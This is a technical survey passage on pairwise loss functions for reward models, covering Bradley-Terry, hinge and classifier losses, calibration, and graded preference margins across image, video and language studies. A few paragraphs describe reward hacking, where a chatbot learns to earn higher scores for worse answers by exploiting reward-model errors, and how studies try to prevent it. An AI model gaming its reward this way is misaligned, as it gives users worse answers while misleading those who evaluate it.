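Bradley-Terry assumes that a given gap in score always means the same probability of preference. In these experiments, the gap alone predicted fairly well whether people would see a difference between shoes, but it predicted this poorly for faces. The scores came from a Ranking SVM, whose loss is not designed to match preference probabilities, so Bradley-Terry scores fitted to the same images might have done better.

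### Accuracy by distance in the ranking

The shoe study has only two levels of difficulty. In *Who's Better?*, Doughty, Damen and Mayol-Cuevas (2017) measured accuracy at many levels. They trained models to judge which of two videos showed more skill at surgery, rolling dough, drawing or using chopsticks. For surgery, they derived the pairs from one expert's scores. For the other tasks, four online workers judged each pair, and the researchers kept only the pairs on which all four agreed.

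They defined the separation of two videos as the number of steps between them in the ranking that these judgments imply. If D is better than C, C better than B and B better than A, then A and D have a separation of 3. For every method and task, accuracy rose with separation and approached 100% for the videos furthest apart. A similar pattern appears when people say how strongly they prefer one chatbot answer to another.

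Disagreement between annotators can't easily explain the low accuracy at small separations in the three everyday tasks, because the workers were unanimous. Four people guessing at random would all agree only one time in eight. Surgery is different, since a difference of one point on an expert's 30-point scale may mean very little.

Doughty and colleagues compared three methods, all with a hinge loss.

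| Task | Ranking SVM, frozen features | Deep ranker, frozen features | Fine-tuned network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 65.2% | 66.1% | 70.2% |
| Dough rolling | 72.0% | 78.1% | 79.4% |
| Drawing | 71.5% | 72.0% | 83.2% |
| Chopsticks | 76.6% | 70.3% | 71.5% |

The fine-tuned network was best on three of the four tasks. In surgery and drawing, its advantage came mainly from pairs a medium distance apart in the ranking. On the chopsticks task, the linear Ranking SVM was 5 points better, entirely because of pairs close together in the ranking. So more capacity and learned features do not always help with fine-grained pairs.

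The chopsticks result rests on only 40 videos. In each test, the researchers trained on pairs from 30 of them and tested on all remaining pairs. Before they removed disputed pairs, 87% of the test pairs therefore included a training video. The Ranking SVM may have won partly because it placed the training videos more accurately, which would help little with new ones.

The same study found a larger benefit from ties than most of the experiments described earlier did. Adding a loss to its network that penalised pairs of similar skill if their scores differed by more than 1 raised accuracy by 4.1 points on drawing, 2.7 on chopsticks and about 1 on the other two tasks. The datasets were small, so the ties may have helped mainly by adding training data.

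### Choosing between nearly identical photographs

The largest recent image study of this kind is by Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-grained Image Aesthetic Assessment*. They gathered 32,217 images in 10,028 series, each containing photographs taken moments apart, images generated from the same prompt or different crops of one picture. Ten trained annotators compared most of the pairs within each series, and the researchers removed pairs that people could not tell apart. The remaining pairs have similar content but differ noticeably in appeal.

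Models trained on ratings of unrelated photographs did poorly here. Their accuracy on pairs of natural photographs ranged from 58.9% to 71.1%, and the best of them had over 8 billion weights. Yang and colleagues trained FGAesQ, a model with about 86 million weights, which reached 77.9% on natural photographs, 70.9% on generated images and 77.4% on crops.

They also tested how the order and mix of training data affected the result. The table compares FGAesQ with Charm, an existing model of similar size. It gives each model's accuracy on close pairs (averaged with F1, which is almost identical here) and the correlation between its ranking of unrelated photographs and the ranking by human ratings.

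| Model | Training | Close pairs | Correlation, unrelated photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charm | ratings | 66.5% | 0.777 |
| Charm | ratings, then close pairs | 69.9% | 0.470 |
| FGAesQ | ratings only | 57.8% | 0.713 |
| FGAesQ | close pairs only | 56.5% | 0.031 |
| FGAesQ | ratings, then close pairs | 63.7% | 0.200 |
| FGAesQ | ratings, then both in alternation | 75.3% | 0.770 |

If scores and ratings are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.777 corresponds to a pairwise accuracy of about 79%, and 0.470 to about 66%. Training Charm on close pairs therefore raised its accuracy on those pairs by 3 points but lowered its accuracy on unrelated photographs by about 13. This is probably because every close pair comes from a single series. Such pairs show which of two sunset photographs is better, but not how sunsets should score relative to portraits. Alternating the two kinds of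 data keeps the scores of different series comparable while the model learns finer distinctions.

The alternating model was also much better on the close pairs than any version trained on one kind of data at a time. This supports the idea that the shoe models did worse because they were trained only on coarse pairs, and it is stronger evidence than the artificial shoes provide because people judged the real pairs directly. It also suggests that replacing the coarse shoe pairs with fine-grained ones would have been a mistake.

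Yang and colleagues then removed parts of their method one at a time. Their ranking loss converts score differences into Bradley-Terry probabilities and trains the model to put a whole series in the right order. Replacing it with more direct training on the ranking lowered accuracy on close pairs from 75.3% to 74.2%. A second component compares the two images region by region, keeps full detail in the half that differs most and shrinks the rest. Removing this component lowered accuracy to 66.6%, a drop almost eight times as large.

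With that component, an image's score depends on the image it is compared with, so FGAesQ does not strictly give each image a single score. When the researchers turned the comparison off after training, so that each image was scored on its own, accuracy fell by only 0.6 points on natural photographs, 2.1 on generated images and 1.0 on crops. A single score per image was enough for most of these fine-grained pairs, provided that the model had learned from the right details.

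## Losses compared in language reward models

A language model normally ends in a layer that gives a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or part of one. To make a reward model, developers replace that layer with one that outputs a single number. The standard recipe, according to *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, uses only the output at the last token of the answer and discards the rest. The network's state at each token depends only on the text up to that point, so only the last state reflects the whole answer. The score is

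s(x) = w·h(x),

where h(x) is the list of numbers that the network has computed by the last token and w holds the weights of the new layer, which start out random. Training on the logistic loss usually adjusts both w and the network that produces h.

In the terms used here, this is a RankNet with a very large scoring network. The field calls it a Bradley-Terry model, after the probability formula, but RankNet is still used as a name in robotics, where *Rewarding DINO* (2026) trains reward models with the same loss and credits it to RankNet. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that the Bradley-Terry formula is useful because it gives a simple loss. Using the name doesn't commit anyone to a theory of human values.

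A language model can also take both answers as input and predict which is better. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes a production chatbot system, trains a joint model of this kind and another that scores each answer separately, both starting from Llama 3.1 70B. The joint model's training data puts the better answer in a random position, so the labels don't teach it to favour the first. Only the separate scores guide the chatbot's training, because reinforcement learning needs a reward for a single answer.

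### Bradley-Terry against separate classifiers

In more than 12,000 runs, Sun and colleagues compared Bradley-Terry with their alternative, an ordinary classifier that scores each answer separately. For each pair, the classifier's loss is

log(1 + exp(−s(preferred))) + log(1 + exp(s(other))).

Suppose both answers are good, and the model scores the preferred one 3 and the other 2. The Bradley-Terry loss is 0.31 because the preferred answer scores 1 higher. The classifier's loss is 2.18, nearly all of it because the rejected answer also has a high score. If the scores were 0.5 and −0.5, the Bradley-Terry loss would be the same, but the classifier's would fall to 0.95. The classifier therefore learns how often an answer is preferred to a typical alternative, which is enough for choosing between answers to the same prompt. It can also use any standard classification algorithm, since it treats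 every answer as a separate example.

The experiment varied seven things.

| What varied | Options |
|---|---|
| Language model writing the answers | Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, each with and without fine-tuning on example answers |
| Prompts | Anthropic's Harmless and Helpful datasets |
| Choice of answers to compare | random, similar or diverse |
| Wrong labels | six levels, from about 5% to 38% |
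| Number of comparisons | 5,000, 10,000, 20,000 or 40,000 |
| Reward model | Bradley-Terry network, classifier network or classifier built from decision trees |
| Random seed | five |

All combinations make 12,960 runs. They were feasible because none retrained a language model. Gemma 2B converted each answer into an embedding once, and the reward models learned from these fixed embeddings, so each run took less than half an hour on one processor core. The two networks had the same three-layer design.

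The researchers simulated the annotators rather than using people. An existing reward model, which they called the golden reward model and treated as the truth, scored every answer. For each pair, a simulated annotator picked the higher-scoring answer with probability σ(β × lead), where lead is the difference between the two scores and a larger β means fewer mistakes.

The test was best-of-500 selection. For each of about 2,300 test prompts per dataset, the language model wrote 500 answers, the trained reward model picked one, and the golden reward model scored the pick. A reward model did well if its picks scored much higher than the language model's ordinary answers. This measure depends on the top of the ranking, so a method could score better on it without having higher pairwise accuracy.

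#### Noise and quantity

With 40,000 comparisons, Bradley-Terry did better than the classifiers when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. As the share of wrong labels rose, its performance fell faster and the classifiers overtook it. At a fixed noise level of β = 1, the classifiers did better with every amount of data from 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons, and they improved more consistently as the data grew. They also generally did better on two more datasets, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback.

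Human judgments are probably noisy enough to favour the classifiers, since even the "much better" judgments in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* implied an error rate of about 15%.

The result is surprising because the simulated annotators followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Choosing with probability σ(β × lead) is the Bradley-Terry formula with every true score multiplied by β, so a false assumption about the annotators can't explain why Bradley-Terry did worse. Overfitting is the more likely cause. For any given lead, the classifier's loss is lowest when the two scores average zero, a constraint that the Bradley-Terry loss lacks. Sun and colleagues used one default configuration for every run, without tuning it to the noise level or the amount of data. A Bradley-Terry network with a well-chosen penalty might have matched the classifier.

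#### Pairs that cross prompts

Annotators normally compare two answers to the same prompt. Sun and colleagues also randomly paired answers to different prompts, with 40,000 comparisons and β = 1. These cross-prompt pairs led to better picks on both datasets, for all six language models and all three kinds of reward model.

Cross-prompt pairs helped more when the same-prompt answers differed less. To create fine-grained pairs, the researchers had the golden reward model rank ten answers to each prompt and compared the middle two. Reward models trained on these pairs often failed to improve on the language model, and cross-prompt pairs helped a great deal. For coarse pairs, the researchers compared the best of the ten answers with the worst, and cross-prompt pairs brought little benefit but no evident harm. Two randomly chosen answers to a prompt differed about as little as the middle two,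 so ordinary preference datasets may consist largely of fine-grained pairs.

Much of this is explained by more reliable labels, which their theory predicts for cross-prompt pairs. But the simulation makes cross-prompt comparison unrealistically easy, because the golden reward model puts all answers on one scale and only the gap between two scores affects the error rate. A person asked whether a recipe is better than an apology letter may have no stable preference. The advantage of cross-prompt pairs may therefore be much smaller with human annotators.

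### Hinge and other losses

Few experiments have changed only the loss of a language reward model. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) ran one in *Skywork-Reward*, training the same 27-billion-parameter model with eight losses. They tested each version on RewardBench, a benchmark where every prompt has one preferred and one rejected answer. The table gives accuracy in each category for six of the losses.

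| Loss | Average | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 93.8% | 95.8% | 91.4% | 92.0% | 96.1% |
| Logistic with temperature | 93.7% | 94.3% | 91.7% | 92.7% | 96.3% |
| Focal | 93.6% | 94.3% | 91.8% | 92.0% | 96.5% |
| Hinge | 93.3% | 94.1% | 90.2% | 92.6% | 96.3% |
| Squared error around a fixed lead | 92.3% | 90.2% | 89.0% | 93.3% | 96.7% |
| Separate classifier | 87.6% | 74.9% | 87.3% | 94.0% | 94.5% |

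The focal loss gives extra weight to pairs that the model gets wrong or barely right. The squared-error loss penalises any lead other than a chosen value, which is the fault that Souri and colleagues pointed out.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues conclude that the logistic loss is the best overall, but its advantage over the hinge loss is half a point and comes mostly from the Chat category. With one score reported for each loss, a gap of this size is weak evidence of a better loss. The second row of the table gives results for the logistic loss with a temperature, which divides every lead by a constant before the loss is computed. A model can cancel this by multiplying all its scores by the same constant. The same rankings are therefore best with or without the temperature, and only the course of training can differ. Yet accuracy on Chat differed by 1.5 points between the two versions, almost as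 much as the 1.7 points between the logistic and hinge losses.

The choice of training data mattered more than the choice of loss. The same 27-billion-weight model had an average accuracy of 88.1% when trained on an existing collection of 700,000 pairs and 93.8% when trained on the 80,000 pairs that the researchers had selected. They later removed about 5,000 pairs whose prompts seemed to overlap with the benchmark, and accuracy rose to 94.3%. This effect was as large as that of replacing the hinge loss with the logistic.

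In the last row, the same classifier loss as in the 12,000-run experiment did far worse than Bradley-Terry. This appears to contradict that experiment, but the two results may be compatible. The 80,000 pairs had been carefully selected and probably had few wrong labels, and Bradley-Terry also won in the simulations when few labels were wrong. The researchers also trained the whole language model instead of a small network on fixed embeddings, and measured accuracy instead of best-of-500 selection. Still, the classifier scored 21 points lower than Bradley-Terry on Chat, which is a good reason to test it before using it in a full-sized reward model.

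#### A comparison with repeated runs

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, compared the logistic and hinge losses on a model with one billion weights. For the hinge loss, they chose a margin of 2 from 0.5, 1, 2 and 4. They tested on 1,024 pairs held out from the training collection and on RewardBench. The standard deviation between runs is in brackets.

| Loss | Held-out pairs | RewardBench |
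|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 93.3% (0.4) | 76.7% (0.1) |
| Hinge | 93.2% (0.2) | 75.8% (0.4) |

The losses were equally good on pairs like those in training. On RewardBench the logistic loss was 0.9 points better, which is more than the usual variation between runs. The gap grew to 4.0 points when the training labels were exact preference probabilities instead of single choices.

The 27-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, rather than people, provided the labels. The researchers converted its score differences to probabilities with a logistic curve and sampled each label from those probabilities, so the labels followed the Bradley-Terry model by construction. Consistency theory guarantees the logistic loss an advantage over the hinge loss only in this situation.

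Liu, Pan and colleagues suggest that the hinge loss did worse because it learns from only some of the pairs and because they searched only a coarse grid of margins. A finer grid might not help much by itself, because max(0, 2 − d) equals 2 × max(0, 1 − d/2). Doubling the margin has the same effect as halving all the scores and doubling the loss, and a network can easily rescale its scores. In a network with little regularisation, the margin mainly affects how far the scores have to move during training, so it needs tuning together with the learning rate.

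### Learning from ratings as well

When a comparison dataset includes numerical ratings, developers must choose between using them directly and converting them into pairs. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) cites work in which pairs produced better mathematical reasoning and better ordering of speech recordings than predicting the numbers directly, but notes that the Atari results of Christiano and colleagues favoured neither approach.

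Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, train one model on both pairwise comparisons and attribute ratings. A shared language model processes each answer and passes the result to two output layers. The first produces a single score and learns from pairs through the logistic loss. The second predicts ratings for several attributes, such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, and learns through the squared error. Training minimises the sum of the two losses.

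The aim is to prevent reward hacking, in which a chatbot learns to get higher scores for worse answers by exploiting errors in the reward model. The researchers trained reward models with two billion weights and used them to guide a chatbot on prompts from a different source than the training data. They used a separate reward model with seven billion weights to judge the answers. They tested both reinforcement learning and best-of-n selection, with n up to 405.

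| Reward model | Judged quality, reinforcement learning | Judged quality, best-of-n |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, also trained to generate text | rose | fell as n grew |
| Separate scores for quality and length | fell | rose slightly |
| Bradley-Terry and attribute models trained separately, then averaged | rose steadily | below Bradley-Terry alone |
| Both output layers on one network | best | best |

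Averaging two separately trained models did poorly in best-of-n selection because good attribute ratings are scarce, which left the attribute model weak. Sharing a network between the two outputs avoided this problem. The Bradley-Terry output alone then did about as well as the average of the two, so the ratings seem to have helped mostly by improving the shared features. Training on comparisons also helped the attribute output. With the same attribute data, a seven-billion-parameter model trained on both tasks outperformed a baseline ten times its size.

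This doesn't show that squared error is a better loss than logistic loss, because the attribute ratings add information that the pairs lack. However, the researchers kept only rated answers that also appeared in the pairs, so the combined model had more labels but no additional text.

They also prove that an answer's average attribute score is at least c × (its Bradley-Terry score) − ε, for some constants c and ε. The theorem explains little, because it assumes bounded features. Both scores are then bounded too, and an inequality of this form always holds if ε is large enough. The experiments support the method much better than the theorem does.

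### Reward models for political texts

Most of these tests used labels from another reward model, but *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (Licht, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) used human comparisons of political texts. Online workers had judged which of two survey answers expressed more fear about immigration, which of two campaign advertisements was more negative, or which of two statements in Congress was more like grandstanding. Each text appeared in about 20 to 40 comparisons, far more than a chatbot answer usually does.

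The researchers fine-tuned language models with the Bradley-Terry loss. They held out 100 texts per dataset, trained only on pairs that contained none of them, and measured accuracy on pairs that contained at least one. They also measured the rank correlation between the models' scores for the 100 texts and reference scores, which came from fitting one free Bradley-Terry score per text to all the human judgments. The table shows accuracy, then rank correlation, for DeBERTa-v3-large, a fairly small language model.

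| Training pairs | Fear | Negativity | Grandstanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 74%, 0.79 | 78%, 0.86 | 64%, 0.67 |
| 1,000 | 75%, 0.83 | 80%, 0.88 | 65%, 0.70 |
| 2,000 | 77%, 0.89 | 80%, 0.89 | 66%, 0.73 |
| All (2,729 to 32,308) | 78%, 0.91 | 81%, 0.91 | 68%, 0.78 |

With a few thousand training pairs, or even a few hundred, this model was competitive with language models of over 70 billion weights that received only instructions and five examples. Llama 3.1 8B, which is much larger than DeBERTa, did better on fear when trained on 500 pairs but no better when trained on all of them.

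Licht and colleagues also trained DeBERTa to predict the free Bradley-Terry scores directly with squared error. This needed more data and gave less stable results, probably because a free score based on a few comparisons is only a rough estimate, but squared error treats it as exact. The pairwise loss uses the comparisons directly, so each one informs the shared weights. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* found the opposite for chatbot answers, but its ratings were separate labels, not estimates derived from the same pairs.

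The grandstanding results also show how noisy judgments can hide progress. Between 500 pairs and the full dataset, accuracy rose by only 4 points, while rank correlation rose from 0.67 to 0.78. With 2,000 pairs, the fine-tuned model was slightly less accurate than Qwen 2.5 72B with five examples (66% against 67%), but its rank correlation was higher (0.73 against 0.66). Accuracy compares predictions with single judgments, many of which are close calls, whereas rank correlation compares them with reference scores that combine many judgments of each text.

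### Calibration

Two models can rank items in nearly the same order but score the gaps between them very differently. When Licht and colleagues had two large language models rate the advertisements without any examples, both models' ratings correlated strongly with the human ranking (0.89 and 0.91). But one model's typical error in the scores was more than twice the other's (0.29 against 0.13), because its ratings clustered around a few values.

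Of the two losses, only the logistic encourages score differences of the right size. Liu, Pan and colleagues tested the effect by converting each model's score differences to probabilities with the logistic formula and measuring the logistic loss against the exact preference probabilities. This loss was 0.574 for the model trained with the logistic loss and 0.607 for the one trained with the hinge loss, compared with 0.693 for a model that always answers 50%. The two trained models had almost the same accuracy on held-out pairs.

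A developer could improve the hinge model's probabilities by scaling all its score differences by a constant fitted on held-out comparisons, but a single constant can't correct scores that exaggerate some differences more than others.

Training with the logistic loss doesn't guarantee good calibration either. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods on two datasets of people's rankings. A separate classifier for each pair of items gave well-calibrated probabilities. Converting these probabilities to one score per item, as Bradley-Terry requires, made calibration poor. The cause was the restriction to a single score, which no choice of loss would remove.

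Thies and colleagues then measured the calibration of reward models on *RewardBench 2*, where each prompt has four candidate answers. They extended the Bradley-Terry formula to four answers by dividing each answer's exp(score) by the sum of all four exponentials. For example, scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0 give the first answer a 61% chance of being the best.

Their measure, expected calibration error, groups predictions by probability and compares the predicted probability in each group with how often the predictions were right. If a model gives some answers an 80% chance of being the best and 70% of them are, that group has an error of 10 points. The final figure is the average error across the groups, weighted by their size.

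Reward models with good calibration also tended to have high accuracy. The link was strongest for safety and for noticing answers that stray from the question, and weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that in the last two categories a small slip can make an answer completely wrong, so a model's confidence is a weaker sign of whether it is right.

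These results don't show whether the models predict human disagreement. The benchmark marks one answer as correct, while the training labels come from people who often disagree. A reward model that correctly learned that 70% of annotators prefer one answer would look underconfident if the benchmark always counted that answer as right. Calibration error alone is also a poor way to choose a model, because a model that gives each of the four answers a 25% chance is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which answer is better.

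### From accuracy to better answers

*RewardBench 2* also found that a reward model's accuracy on the benchmark correlated strongly with the quality of the chatbot answers it picked in best-of-n selection. Accuracies on the benchmark are lower than pairwise accuracies because the right answer has to beat three others. If the rewards are roughly normally distributed, a model that ranks the right answer above a given wrong one 80% of the time ranks it above all three only about 61% of the time.

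Pairwise accuracy should matter for best-of-n selection. If a reward model's scores and the true quality of answers to one prompt follow a joint normal distribution, the model's pairwise accuracy against the true order determines the average gain from selection. The table gives this gain in standard deviations of answer quality.

| Pairwise accuracy | Best of 10 | Best of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.48 | 0.94 |
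| 70% | 0.90 | 1.78 |
| 80% | 1.24 | 2.46 |
| 100% | 1.54 | 3.04 |

The calculation fails if the reward model makes rare but large mistakes. Suppose one answer in 200 has a flaw, such as endless repetition, that the model scores above everything else. Only 1% of random pairs contain such an answer, so the flaw lowers accuracy on a test set of these pairs by at most one percentage point. But a set of 500 answers has a 92% chance of containing one, which the model will then pick, compared with 5% for a set of 10. This is one way quality can fall as n grows, as it did for one of the reward models that Zhang and colleagues tested.

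For reinforcement learning, *RewardBench 2* found a weaker link between reward model accuracy and chatbot quality. Chatbots trained with low-accuracy reward models were poor, but above a moderate level, higher accuracy made little difference. Reward models also did worse than expected from their accuracy when they and the chatbot came from different base models.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, offer an explanation based on reward variance, which is how much the scores differ among the answers that the chatbot currently writes. Suppose a chatbot gives one of two answers with equal probability. The push towards the better answer in each training step is proportional to

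p × (1 − p) × lead,

where p is the probability of the better answer. With a lead of 2 the push is 0.5, and with a lead of 0.1 it is only 0.025. Both reward models order the pair correctly, but the second one teaches the chatbot 20 times more slowly. Razin and colleagues prove that even a perfectly accurate reward model can train a chatbot very slowly for this reason, and that a less accurate one with higher variance can do better within a limited time.

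Many training methods fix part of this problem by rescaling the rewards to a standard spread, as Christiano and colleagues did. A reward model whose scores are all too close together then need not slow training. Rescaling over a whole batch doesn't help if the chatbot's usual answers to one prompt get nearly the same score, while scores differ widely between prompts or between good and terrible answers. The variance also depends on the chatbot, so the best reward model for one chatbot may be a poor choice for another. High variance doesn't make up for poor accuracy, because large score differences in the wrong direction make the chatbot worse faster.

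The results of Zhang and colleagues are further evidence against judging a reward model by one number, since a single accuracy figure can't predict how it will perform in both reinforcement learning and best-of-n selection. The model that also learned to generate text improved the chatbot in reinforcement learning but made best-of-n selection worse, while the model with a separate score for length did the opposite.

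Liu, Zeng and colleagues raised their largest model's RewardBench average to 96.8% with further data selection, but held back its release because they couldn't tell whether the gain would carry over to reinforcement learning or came from overfitting to the benchmark. *CharacterFlywheel* guards against reward hacking by evaluating the trained chatbot with both the joint model and the one that guided its training. This should catch some errors, but the two models may share others because they learned from the same preference data and started from the same language model.

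## Graded preferences in language reward models

Annotators who compare chatbot answers often record how much better their choice is, from "slightly better" to "much better". These labels predict well which pairs a reward model will get right, but training on them has produced gains of about a point at best in experiments with human labels.

### Accuracy at each strength

*Llama 2* (2023), the paper on Meta's second family of language models, reports reward model accuracy by strength of preference, which annotators rated at one of four levels. Meta trained one reward model on helpfulness and another on safety, and held out 1,000 comparisons from each weekly batch for testing.

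| Reward model | Test pairs | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | helpfulness | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.9% | 54.7% |
| Safety | safety | 94.3% | 76.3% | 65.7% | 55.3% |
| Helpfulness | safety | 89.9% | 73.2% | 63.8% | 54.5% |
| Safety | helpfulness | 64.6% | 57.5% | 53.8% | 52.2% |

The helpfulness model's accuracy on helpfulness comparisons fell by 26 points from the strongest preferences to the weakest, about as much as accuracy fell between coarse and fine-grained shoe images. The safety model's accuracy on safety comparisons fell by 39 points. These models date from 2023, so the table is a poor guide to the accuracy of current reward models. Newer models will probably also be less accurate on weaker preferences, because people judge close pairs inconsistently.

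Noise probably explains only part of the drop in accuracy as preferences weaken. The repeated judgments in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* implied accuracy limits of roughly 85% for "much better" and 71% for "slightly better". If those limits applied to Meta's data, noise would account for about 14 of the 20 points between the helpfulness model's accuracy on "significantly better" and "slightly better" pairs.

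A strong preference can also be hard to predict. On helpfulness comparisons, the safety model picked the significantly better answer only 64.6% of the time. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, existing general-purpose reward models averaged 58.8% accuracy on the "much better" pairs, even when their input included the remembered facts. In both cases, the models had not learned the reasons for people's preferences.

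Average accuracy therefore depends on the mix of preference strengths in the test set. The helpfulness model would average 66% with equal numbers of pairs at each strength, but 62% if the shares were 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% from strongest to weakest. As Meta's chatbot improved, the share of pairs with a negligible difference grew sharply. *Llama 2* argues that accuracy on the clear pairs matters most for improving the chatbot. That is plausible while a chatbot still writes many bad answers, but once most of its answers are good, most of what it can still learn is in the close pairs.

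### Agreement between annotators

For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), three to five people judged each pair of answers on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no option for a tie. Their agreement on direction and strength together was moderate, with a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.489, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The weighting penalises large disagreements more heavily.

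They then kept the three most similar judgments of each pair, dropped the 10% of pairs where even these spanned more than 2 points, and dropped another 22% whose average rounded to zero. Kappa rose to 0.878. The remaining labels are more reliable, but the filter removed many of the closest pairs, so a reward model trained on this dataset learns from few of them.

The strength labels are informative. They correlated at 0.90 with the difference between the two answers' helpfulness ratings, although the same people gave both the labels and the ratings, which probably raised the correlation. When two answers had the same rating, annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases. Comparisons evidently capture small differences that a five-point rating scale misses.

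More recently, Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, set aside one annotator's judgment at a time in HelpSteer3, the successor to HelpSteer2. Their results seem at first to show near-perfect agreement, but they used only cases where the remaining annotators all preferred the same answer.

| Average strength given by the other annotators | Judgments set aside | Agreement on direction |
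|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 | 3,236 | 96.35% |
| between 1.5 and 2.5 | 1,864 | 100% |
| 2.5 to 3 | 2,065 | 100% |

The filter may have produced the two perfect scores. If HelpSteer3 went through the same filter as HelpSteer2, a pair could not contain two judgments of 2 and one of −1, because they span 3 points. A dissenting judgment could remain only if both other annotators said "slightly better", which would put the pair in the first row. The check supports the view that stronger preferences are more reproducible, but gives little information about how often people agree before filtering.

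### Small errors that matter

A small change in wording can greatly affect the quality of a response. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of such cases. For chat, GPT-4o wrote both the correct and the incorrect answers, and people checked that the incorrect ones contained the intended factual errors. For coding and mathematics, the researchers used automatic tests and known answers to pick one correct and one incorrect solution by the same model.

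In one example, two answers are identical except that the right one says Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition and the wrong one says quantum entanglement. A reward model scored them 4.48 and 4.47, which under Bradley-Terry means a 50.2% chance that people prefer the right answer. A longer version of the wrong answer scored 4.66.

When nearly 40 reward models were tested on a benchmark in 2024, even leading ones averaged only about 70% accuracy. The benchmark's easy, normal and hard levels measure how much style interferes, not how strongly one answer is preferred. At the hard level, the wrong answer has the more attractive style, such as greater length or more formatting, and leading models averaged 46.6%, slightly worse than guessing. Low accuracy on pairs that look alike therefore need not come from noisy labels, because the correct answer in these pairs is usually clear.

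A reward model's score can also depend on the source of the test labels. RewardBench's Chat-Hard category tests whether reward models can tell great answers from good ones. The best model by Wang, Bukharin and colleagues scored 85.7% on it, against 91.4% for Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model. The gap was at most 2.2 points on the three subsets with human labels, but between 10.8 and 19.2 points on the three labelled by GPT-4. The researchers suspect that Skywork's training data included GPT-4 judgments. If so, much of its lead on Chat-Hard comes from having learned GPT-4's preferences.

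### Adding strength to the loss

Let d again be the preferred answer's lead in score, and let m be the strength label, from 1 for "slightly better" to 3 for "much better". The plain logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−d)), ignores m. Developers can bring it in by changing the loss in one of these ways:

- subtract a margin from the lead: log(1 + exp(−(d − m)));
- multiply the loss by a weight: m × log(1 + exp(−d));
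- replace the certain label with a soft target z, such as 0.75 for "slightly better": z × log(1 + exp(−d)) + (1 − z) × log(1 + exp(d)).

Ranking SVM also has a margin, but it is the same for every pair. The next table shows how strongly a single pair pushes up the preferred answer's lead. The soft targets are 0.75 for "slightly better" and 1 for "much better".

| Loss | Slightly better, d = 0 | Slightly better, d = 2 | Much better, d = 0 | Much better, d = 2 |
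|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Margin | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| Weight | 0.50 | 0.12 | 1.50 | 0.36 |
| Soft target | 0.25 | −0.13 | 0.50 | 0.12 |

Only with the soft target does training ever push a pair's lead back down. For a "slightly better" pair, this happens once the lead passes 1.10, where the model's probability for the preferred response is 75%. With a margin or a weight, training keeps pushing every pair's lead upwards, however slight the preference.

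The losses also treat disagreement differently. Suppose 75% of people find A much better than B and 25% find B much better than A. The plain and weighted losses are lowest when A leads by 1.10, which corresponds to the true share of 75%. With a margin of 3, the loss is lowest at a lead of 3.70, which the usual formula converts to a probability of 98%. A margin can therefore make a reward model badly overconfident even with unlimited data.

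Weights and soft targets can change the order itself. Suppose 40% of people find A much better and 60% find B slightly better.

| Loss | A's best lead |
|---|---|
| Plain | −0.41 |
| Margin | −0.40 |
| Weight | 0.69 |
| Soft target | 0.20 |

The weighted loss and the soft target rank A above B, although most people prefer B. This ranking lowers pairwise accuracy, which counts every judgment equally. It is a mistake only if the developer wants to satisfy the majority rather than give strong preferences more influence.

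### Margins and weights in practice

Meta tested two sets of margins on its helpfulness reward model. The small margins ranged from 1 for "significantly better" to 0 for "negligibly better", and the large ones from 3 to 0.

| Margins | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1% | 66.9% | 59.8% | 54.5% | 62.5% |
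| Small | 80.4% | 67.3% | 60.4% | 55.0% | 63.0% |
| Large | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |

Margins helped most on the strongest preferences, but by less than 2 points. Large margins did slightly worse than small ones on the closest pairs. One likely reason is that large margins increase the gradient from strong pairs but not from the closest pairs, whose margin is 0. Margins also drove the scores towards two extremes, as the calculation above suggests. *Llama 2* warns that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such a shift.

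*Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) reports similarly small gains from its own margin-based method. A model with 7 billion weights improved from 71.68% to 71.95% on one dataset and from 77.69% to 78.34% on another. Margins never became standard. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the developers of Llama 3 dropped them after seeing diminishing gains at larger scale. Liu, Pan and colleagues report that the developers still collected four levels of preference strength, but treated the top two as the same and discarded the weaker pairs.

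Wang, Bukharin and colleagues compared the plain loss, the loss with a margin and the weighted loss by training Llama 3.1 70B on the same 6,766 pairs from their filtered dataset, tuning the learning rate for each loss. They trained each version twice, starting once from the ordinary chatbot and once from a reward model already trained to predict helpfulness ratings. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench.

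| Loss | Average, from chatbot | Chat-Hard, from chatbot | Average, from ratings model | Chat-Hard, from ratings model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 91.5% | 80.3% | 92.7% | 82.9% |
| Margin | 91.5% | 78.5% | 93.0% | 83.8% |
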